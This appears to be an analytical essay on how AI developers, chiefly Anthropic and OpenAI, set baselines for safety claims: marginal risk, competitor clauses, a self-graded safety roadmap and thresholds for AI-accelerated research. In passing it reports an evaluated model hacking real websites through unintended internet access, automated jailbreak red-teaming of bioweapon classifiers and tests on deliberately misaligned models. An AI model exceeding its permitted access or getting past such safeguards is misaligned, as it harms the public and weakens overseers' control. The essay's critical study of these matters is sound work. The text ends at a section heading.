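OpenAI's test for invented facts, SimpleQA, shows how this can happen. It has about 4,000 short factual questions. The August GPT-5 answered 46% correctly and gave false answers to 49%, so it presumably declined to answer the other 5%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave false answers to about 91% (49 out of 54). Suppose a later model answers 60% correctly but still gives false answers to 91% of the rest. Its rate of false answers falls to 36%. The developer could report a drop of about a quarter in invented facts, even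 though the model is no more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly.

OpenAI's October gains probably did not come from general improvement. Between the August and October versions, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% and false answers rose from 49% to 52%. SimpleQA tests only factual knowledge, so the model could still have become better at understanding users. OpenAI also described GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking as "on par" on its tests for prohibited content, which suggests that safety scores do not always rise with each generation.

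Greater capability can make a new model's remaining failures worse, even when its failure rate has really fallen. Suppose an old model answers 10 of every 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, and 1% of its answers would work. A new model answers only 5 of every 1,000, but 20% of its answers would work. The new model fails half as often but gives working help ten times as often, once per 1,000 requests instead of once per 10,000.

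To credit safety training with an improvement, a developer would need to know how the new model would have scored without that training. It could estimate this by testing a version of the new model from before the training.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, which tests might miss. The argument uses earlier models to predict how newer ones will behave, so it works only if they are similar in the ways that matter. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and it supports its conclusion with other evidence, including tests of the new models.

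### Small increases in risk that add up

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

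The choice of baseline matters more with every release. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack was 0.1% a year before modern AI, and each new model raises the existing chance by a tenth. Suppose also that developers have agreed not to release a model that raises the risk by more than 15%.

| Models released | Chance of an attack each year | Latest model's increase, post-AI baseline | Total increase, pre-AI baseline |
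|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 0.67% | 10% | 573% |

With a post-AI baseline, every model passes even though the risk rises almost sevenfold over twenty releases, whereas with a pre-AI baseline the second model already fails. Every model can pass without any developer exaggerating, because each release raises the post-AI baseline for the next one. A developer's own earlier models can raise it too.

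The post-AI baseline is still the natural choice for some decisions. If nineteen dangerous models are already in use and will stay in use, withholding a twentieth avoids only the risk that model would add, provided that its release would not encourage others to release more. The pre-AI baseline shows whether the total risk has become unacceptable, but not which developer should act. The workshop paper recommends that developers say which baseline they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptably high.

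### Tools from 2021 and models from 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide. OpenAI then requires safeguards before it releases the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, uses the same baseline.

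Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a rare, world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

In principle, Anthropic's later date makes its baseline more permissive than OpenAI's. The best models of 2023 could already help with some scientific questions, and OpenAI would count that help as an increase, whereas Anthropic would not. But the two thresholds are hard to compare in practice, because OpenAI's covers novices and known weapons, while Anthropic's covers skilled teams and new weapons. Anthropic has a separate threshold for known weapons that, like OpenAI's, covers people with basic technical training,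 but it gives no baseline year.

A fixed year has two advantages as a baseline. Developers cannot raise it by releasing another model, and researchers can approximate it in an experiment by giving a control group only the tools available that year. The control group then provides a measured baseline, as the comparison areas did in the Medicare trial.

A developer that fixes a baseline year in its capability threshold can still consider rivals' models later. OpenAI uses a pre-AI baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. But when its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether the model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models.

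### When a rival has weaker safeguards

At least six of the thirteen frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors. These clauses are fairly recent. In 2023 Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. By October 2024 it could consider loosening them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may adjust its security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

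OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

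If a rival's model will explain to anyone how to make a dangerous virus, attackers can use it even when OpenAI's model refuses to discuss the subject, and the refusal deprives legitimate biologists of a useful tool. Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and colleagues suggest that the clauses may also exist because safeguards take time and money, though this reason doesn't appear in any of the frameworks.

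All this assumes that dangerous users would switch to the rival's model. Suppose 100 people each try once to misuse AI in a year. Company A's safeguards let 1% of attempts succeed, and company B's let 10% succeed. If all 100 people already use B, about 10 succeed whatever A does. But if 70 of them use A because they know it better, only 3.7 succeed on average. If A then loosens its safeguards until 9% of attempts succeed, the total rises to 9.3. A's safeguards are still stronger than B's, but the number of successful attempts has more than doubled. A would break OpenAI's first condition, but detecting this would require knowing how many people would have switched.

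Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can make this judgement reliably. A developer would have to establish what a rival's model can do, how good its safeguards are, and how lowering its own safeguards would affect total risk. Developers can find it difficult to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it could not yet determine whether the model had crossed a threshold. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider could easily underestimate them.

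A developer that overestimates a rival's model, or underestimates that model's safeguards, sets the baseline too high and makes its own contribution look too small. This could be an honest error, but competitive pressure makes mistakes in that direction more likely. The clauses make it possible to inflate the baseline, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so.

The argument about switching is weaker still for accidents. If a model gives harmful health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever rival models do. Rival models also don't reduce the risk that a model escapes human control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. Models can also be more dangerous together, because an attacker can use each for what it does best.

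Williams and colleagues compare the reasoning to a legal problem about asbestos. A worker has spent time in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that their mine made no marginal difference, because the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable.

The brief also warns of a race to the bottom. OpenAI's third condition prevents it from becoming the least protective developer, but every developer could still move close to whichever one is. Standards could also decline gradually, with each company accepting an increase in risk that looks small on its own. OpenAI's clause may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

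### Anthropic's extra approvals

Anthropic replaced its own clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead despite high risk from the industry as a whole, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

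Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve it. This makes it harder for the two executives to rely on a convenient comparison. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major, and relying on marginal risk does not by itself require an outside review, though the trust can request one.

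Anthropic also made stricter commitments for models powerful enough to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically, and these depend on its rivals' models and safety measures. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their overall protection.

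OpenAI may weaken its safeguards only if it has firm evidence about a rival, so its requirements stay the same when it knows little. Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on firm evidence, which means they do not bind the company when it lacks information about rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that this will often happen, but says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well.

Critics object that Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 blog post by thezvi, describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Among other complaints, Calvin objected that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions the company had made, including strictly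 filtering biological requests and delaying a model called Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back voluntarily, but Calvin was complaining about what it has promised to do.

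## Anthropic's safety roadmap: goals the developer sets and grades

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic chooses the goals, forecasts what it can achieve by each date and later decides whether it has succeeded. Like a British network company that forecasts its own costs, it can make a good result easier to report by forecasting pessimistically.

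### Where the forecasts come in

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as "ambitious but achievable" and "not hard commitments". The company removes sensitive details from the public roadmap and shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It can change the goals but promises to try not to weaken them simply because it cannot meet them.

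The schedule depends partly on when models will become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) considers it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its AI systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. If dangerous models arrive sooner than forecast, Anthropic could meet every target on time and still be too late. But the forecast left the company little extra time, because early 2027 was only about a year away when Anthropic published it.

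Anthropic also has to forecast how much its staff can finish by each date. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed and altered goals, lists a confidence level for most of them. The company was "highly confident" that it would finish a report on data retention, for example, but had only "moderate confidence" in a research goal about testing its safeguards.

If Anthropic's models become able to automate research, its plan consists largely of the roadmap goals. For the industry as a whole, the company recommends much more at that point, including a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. The roadmap goals reflect what Anthropic expects to achieve, which is a lower baseline, so the company could meet all of them and still fall short of what it thinks would keep the risk low.

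### The goals after eight months

Anthropic set its first goals on 19 February 2026 and keeps a public log of changes. The latest entries date from 19 October.

| Goal | First target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; two begun |
| Write a report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Finish the first phase of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
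| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype for verifying model outputs | 30 September 2026 | Declared met |
| Uphold the Claude models' constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Beat outside testers at getting past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Declared met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
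| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The goal on data retention was easy to meet. Anthropic had to write an internal report and then, within six weeks, either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, because it was already working on data retention for certain future models and didn't think a public deadline would help. One of the two policy goals that Anthropic added in October is similar. It requires the company, by 15 January 2027, to publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so Anthropic can miss the goal only by publishing neither. The other goal requires a proposal on embedding independent evaluators in AI companies by 15 December 2026.

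The mock research environment was harder to grade. Anthropic wanted to simulate, on a very small scale, how its researchers would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The first phase was to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on security across the company, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

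In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had built a prototype, made the inventory and begun using some of the controls, but it had not focused on physical security. Whether it met the goal depends on the wording. The September deadline applied only to the inventory and the analysis, and a working prototype goes beyond those. But the full project included physical security, and the log entry includes no estimate of costs or timelines.

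The length of the delay also depends on the baseline. The first phase was four and a half months late measured from the May deadline. But in February Anthropic had said only that each project should answer its main questions within six months, and 30 September is just within six months of the April start.

In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible soon, but by October it was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". If it meant similar systems both times, its May forecast was too pessimistic. It may have learned from building the prototype, and it did not present the change as beating a target.

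The alignment goal concerned the constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic retired the goal eighteen days after the target date without marking it as met or missed. It said it had kept the public constitution up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. It said it had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended".

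Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason, although both methods could be missing the same problems. Anthropic gave no reason for doing less testing on misaligned models. In February it had expressed moderate confidence in the goal's interpretability work and high confidence in the rest, which presumably included this testing. It fell short on the part it had been more confident about, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had padded its forecast.

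Before retiring the goal, Anthropic had loosened one of its deadlines. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic changed the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would move from the start of April to the end of August. Anthropic described the edit as a clarification.

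### Twenty-four comparisons with human testers

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to block its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. It also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, or ways around this protection. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to test them) that is at least as good at finding jailbreaks as "all of our bug bounty participants" together.

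Anthropic announced in October that it had met this goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with people who took part in bounties between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

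This baseline has several strengths. Anthropic measured what people achieved instead of forecasting it, the system attacked the same classifiers with the same questions, and the best human entry is a harder standard than the average one. Luck is unlikely to explain the system's results. The 24 pairs are not independent, because each question appears three times, but the system won at least two of the three comparisons on every question. If it and the best human entry had been equally good, it would have won most of the comparisons on all eight questions only about once in 256 attempts.

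But Anthropic controlled most of the comparison. It ran the bounties, so it presumably wrote or approved the questions, and it has not said whether it used other questions besides these eight. The size of the rewards and the choice of participants also affect how good the best human entry is, so a company could get a weaker human baseline by offering smaller prizes, without changing its automated system.

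The best single entry is also a poor measure of what hundreds of people can do together. Suppose participants find five different ways past a classifier on one question, the best of which scores 60 out of 100, and the automated system finds only one, which scores 70. The system wins, but the participants have shown the engineers five weaknesses to repair. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial "in aggregate", the test it had set in February, but the 24 results do not establish this. They also cover only biological weapons, although the original goal included chemical ones.

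Anthropic was also the judge, and its announcement gives no scores, so a narrow win would look the same as a wide one. The company said it planned to publish a fuller account, which would need to include the questions, scoring rules and any human entries the system had learned from. Some of that could help attackers, so an independent reviewer may have to check it privately.

The early finish is much weaker evidence than the comparison. Anthropic had called this a research problem in which progress was hard to predict, so finishing a few months early or late would not be surprising. If the system relies on Anthropic's AI models, general improvements in those models may also have sped up the work.

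### How ordinary progress can beat a target

Suppose a developer's engineers have been fixing 10 security weaknesses a month and will fix another 120 over the next year at the same rate. The developer bases its public target on an internal forecast that outsiders cannot see.

| Internal forecast (fixes a month) | Public target for the year | Actual fixes | Result the developer can report |
|---|---|---|---|
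| 14 | 168 | 120 | Missed by 29% |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | Met |
| 7 | 84 | 120 | Beaten by 43% |

With the lowest forecast, the engineers pass the target during the ninth month, and the developer can announce that it finished more than three months early even though nobody worked faster. The developer with the most ambitious forecast looks worst, although all three have made the same progress. Publishing the past rate of 10 a month would let readers see the difference immediately.

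The low forecast could still be honest. The developer may have expected two engineers to leave, or failed to foresee that AI tools would speed up the work. A large total also proves little by itself. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. To tell whether that was faster than planned, readers would need to know how many issues the company had expected to fix and how many remain.

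The roadmap, its log and the published criticism discussed here contain no evidence that Anthropic made its forecasts pessimistic in order to beat them. The delayed security project and the admitted shortfall in alignment testing suggest that it doesn't set only easy targets, but it could still have padded a particular goal. Evidence of padding would have to come from inside the company, for example an engineer's estimate that was much earlier than the date Anthropic published.

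A longer record would also make it easier to check the forecasts. If "moderate confidence" means a 60% chance of success, a company with honest forecasts should miss about four such goals in ten. It would meet ten out of ten only about 0.6% of the time, assuming that success on one goal does not affect the others. Anthropic has not given a number for the phrase, and one early success is consistent with a 60% chance.

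### The argument over flexible goals

Anthropic mainly argues that public goals help get difficult work done. Safety projects need people from departments with different managers and can conflict with commercial priorities. A published date gives everyone the same reason to cooperate. Anthropic points to protections it introduced in May 2025 under its earlier policy, which it says proved feasible. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one.

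Stricter promises can also distort the company's judgement. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. The main penalty for missing a roadmap goal is embarrassment. A lighter penalty gives a company less reason to exaggerate its success, but also less reason to do the work.

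The two researchers, who work at GovAI, object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They do not accuse the company of padding its forecasts. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap goals, which an auditor could check more easily than a claim to have "broadly achieved" something. Still, their overall view of the new policy became more positive, partly because concrete goals make Anthropic's progress easier to assess.

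The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and that even its "commitments" were not really commitments. This criticism is a fair description of the roadmap, because Anthropic has already moved one date and retired one goal without any formal consequence. But Mathur reports that the company voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to meet higher safety standards. Anthropic says the delay is at least six weeks, measured from a start date in its own schedule.

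OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability thresholds instead of dates. This avoids having to forecast when dangerous models will appear, but it does not show whether the safeguards will be ready. Dated goals can reveal, before a dangerous model exists, that a developer is falling behind. Anthropic hopes other developers will publish roadmaps too, and so do Williams and Freund. Ranking developers by the share of goals they met would unfairly favour those that made the most pessimistic forecasts.

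### What outsiders can check

The archive is the roadmap's best safeguard against quiet changes. Anyone can compare each version of a goal with the previous one to see which dates changed and what explanation Anthropic gave. The company must also discuss roadmap changes and missed goals in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

Checking whether Anthropic met a goal is much harder. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not the quality of the results. The review could confirm that Anthropic posted an update about red-teaming, but not that its red-teaming system outperformed people in a fair comparison. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. According to *Anthropic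 Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

In an earlier voluntary review, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought an internal survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that a reader with only Anthropic's summary could not have spotted. The criticism concerned the reasoning more than the level of risk. In October, thezvi noted that METR had questioned a risk report's methodology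 while affirming that the risk was low.

Other problems become public only when Anthropic discloses them. In February its roadmap said that classifiers protected its most powerful models, with exemptions for trusted users. But from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons were not running on a large set of conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic revealed this in its August risk report. The disclosure is evidence of candour, but it also shows that the roadmap's account of existing protections was incomplete for months and that readers had no way to know.

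Past failures could provide a better test of one of the open goals. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour. Thezvi points out that the company failed to notice 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, three of which involved hacking real websites. It found them only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. Anthropic could run its new monitoring on those records and publish how many of the cases it catches, which would still be self-grading, but on cases the company had not chosen.

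## Measuring whether AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic's safety roadmap is largely a plan for when its models can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. To decide whether it has reached that threshold, the company compares how fast its models are improving with how fast they would have improved without much help from AI. Anthropic estimates this baseline itself, mostly from data that outsiders cannot see. On 10 November 2026, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than measurements of current ones.

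### Why the pace of progress became a threshold

The threshold for AI research concerns the developer's own work, unlike a threshold for biological weapons, which concerns what a user could do with a single model. If models help build better models, and those help even more, dangerous abilities could appear faster than the developer can test for them or prepare safeguards. Anthropic warns in its policy that faster AI research alone could make threats in other fields, such as weapons development, emerge very quickly.

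Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating research. The replacement test needs no baseline pace, but it could be met too late, because AI might speed up research enormously while people still do part of the work. The acceleration test can give an earlier warning, but only if the company knows what pace would have been normal.

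### Twice as fast as two baselines

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at double each of these rates:

- the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research;
- the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.

The expected rate is a projected baseline and the observed one is historical. Since progress has to be twice as fast as both, the higher one decides:

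threshold pace = 2 × the higher of (expected pace, fastest sustained pace)

It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy explains a doubled rate by starting from a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years produce 81-fold growth, so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Squaring the baseline also magnifies any error in it. If the company mistakenly thinks that twelvefold growth is normal, the threshold rises from 81-fold to 144-fold.

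The calculation is simpler on an index where past progress has roughly followed a straight line, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. This index combines many tests into a single score, and doubling the pace means gaining twice as many points a year. Suppose a developer's models gain 30 points in a year. If the expected pace was 14 points, progress is 2.1 times as fast as expected and the developer has crossed the threshold. If the expected pace was 16, progress is only 1.9 times as fast and it hasn't. Two analysts could therefore agree on every test score and still reach opposite conclusions because their estimates of the expected pace differ by two points.

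### How the baseline changed

Anthropic has rewritten this baseline several times.

| Version | Pace that progress has to double |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (2.1) | Average growth in effective computing power from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 (3.0) | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 (3.1) | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions |
| July 2026 (3.4) | That expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without such contributions |

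In 2025 Anthropic estimated the past rate at about 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after a model's main training. The threshold was therefore roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. The 3 was an informal estimate, and using 2 instead would have cut the threshold by more than half.

In February 2026, Anthropic kept 2018 to 2024 as the baseline but asked whether a model could compress two years of that progress into one. Readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the pace of progress, and described the new wording as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. But Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog, and it had replaced a fixed historical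 period with its own estimate of what would happen without AI. Nobody can check that estimate against records, as they could check progress in the earlier baseline years.

The July version settled a case that the April wording had left open. Suppose progress has been steady at 14 points a year. Human researchers are running out of easy improvements and would now manage only 7 points on their own, but AI makes up the difference. The April test would count this as an acceleration because progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. The July test would not, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, and that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help build better ones. That reasoning is fair if the danger lies in speed, but AI already contributes half the progress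 in this example, which could make the research harder to supervise even at the old pace.

Adding a second baseline can make the threshold harder to reach but never easier. If the expected pace is 14 points and the fastest sustained pace was 16, a year with 30 points passes the April test but fails the July one. I would hesitate to call this moving the goalposts, since Anthropic published the change with its reasons and declared the stricter threshold met four months later.

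Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated after its August risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch story, says the company is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

### OpenAI's comparison with 2024

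OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead uses a fixed baseline year, 2024. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

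Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline for weapons, this baseline does not rise as models improve. But a fivefold acceleration is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's twofold one. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before it met that part of the test. The framework also does not define how large an improvement counts as a generation, so people could still dispute the ratio even though the baseline year is fixed.

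### When the baseline absorbs the acceleration

A developer that keeps updating its idea of normal progress may never notice an acceleration. In this example, AI makes progress about 40% faster every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | – | – |
| 2 | 20 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 28 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 39 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

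The developer reaches the threshold in year 3 if progress is measured against year 1, but never reaches it if each year is measured against the previous one, however fast progress becomes. The same thing happens with marginal risk when the baseline includes rivals' models and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Anthropic's policy qualifies both baselines with the phrase "in the absence of significant AI contributions", so years in which AI did much of the research cannot count as normal. The policy also requires three model generations, so one unusually good model cannot set the historical baseline.

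Someone still has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was fairly confident a speedup in 2025 came from factors other than AI, although it considered AI a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. If the faster pace lasted for three generations before AI contributed much, it belongs in the baseline. Suppose progress ran at 14 points a year before 2025 and 18 during it. Including 2025 raises the threshold from 28 points to 36. Anthropic holds most of the evidence about what caused the speedup, so it could raise its baseline unfairly, but there is no evidence that it has.

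### Where the trend bends

The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of dates. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's previous trend. Anthropic calculated the change in slope for different starting points, using its own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal tests.

| Model at which the new trend starts | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
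|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The pace before the break hardly changes, but the pace after it more than doubles, and the two ratios fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the steeper slope covers a short period. If a model scores 8 points more than one released two months earlier, the pace is 48 points a year. If the developer had released the same model a month later, the pace would have been 32.

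Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. It interviewed the staff involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. The company said this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. It did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. This is consistent with Mythos Preview being an exception, although a model finished so soon afterwards could hardly have benefited much from it.

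Anthropic published both ratios, which let readers see how much the result depended on the choice of break. A developer that reported only the ratio for the break at Opus 4.5 could have accurately said that progress had not doubled.

### Asking staff how much faster they work

Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to survey employees, who can compare their work with and without it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the sample too small and objected to how the questions were framed. Its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

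A gap in the report's argument was a bigger problem than the missing response that Anthropic had counted as negative. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, which the report had overlooked. METR said that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it agreed that the risk was very low after considering later evidence, including its own tests of the model. After Anthropic prepared corrections, METR published an updated review alongside the original, but recommended that readers use the original because it assessed the report as first received.

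A later poll about Mythos Preview had 130 responses from employees who chose to take part. On average, they estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Even a perfectly accurate survey would not settle whether the pace had doubled, since the answer also depends on how productivity translates into progress.

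### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work reached AL5.

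Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to rate the work. If Claude really led 13% of tasks and the rater wrongly counted 15% of the others as led by Claude, the index would be 26%, twice the true figure. But with the same error rate, February's index would have been at least 15%. A constant error rate therefore cannot explain the rise, though a change in the rater or in how staff recorded their work could. Anthropic could test for this by having one model rate the work from both months and asking people to check a sample.

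The index measures the share of work that AI leads, not how fast research goes. Suppose the 26% that AI leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and AI now does it instantly. If everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with most of the rest, so the true effect could be much larger, but it can't be calculated from the index alone.

The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can publish it regularly. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Anthropic urged other developers to release similar figures using a public method, arguing that they should minimise the gap between what leading companies and the public know.

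### METR's estimate of 1.9

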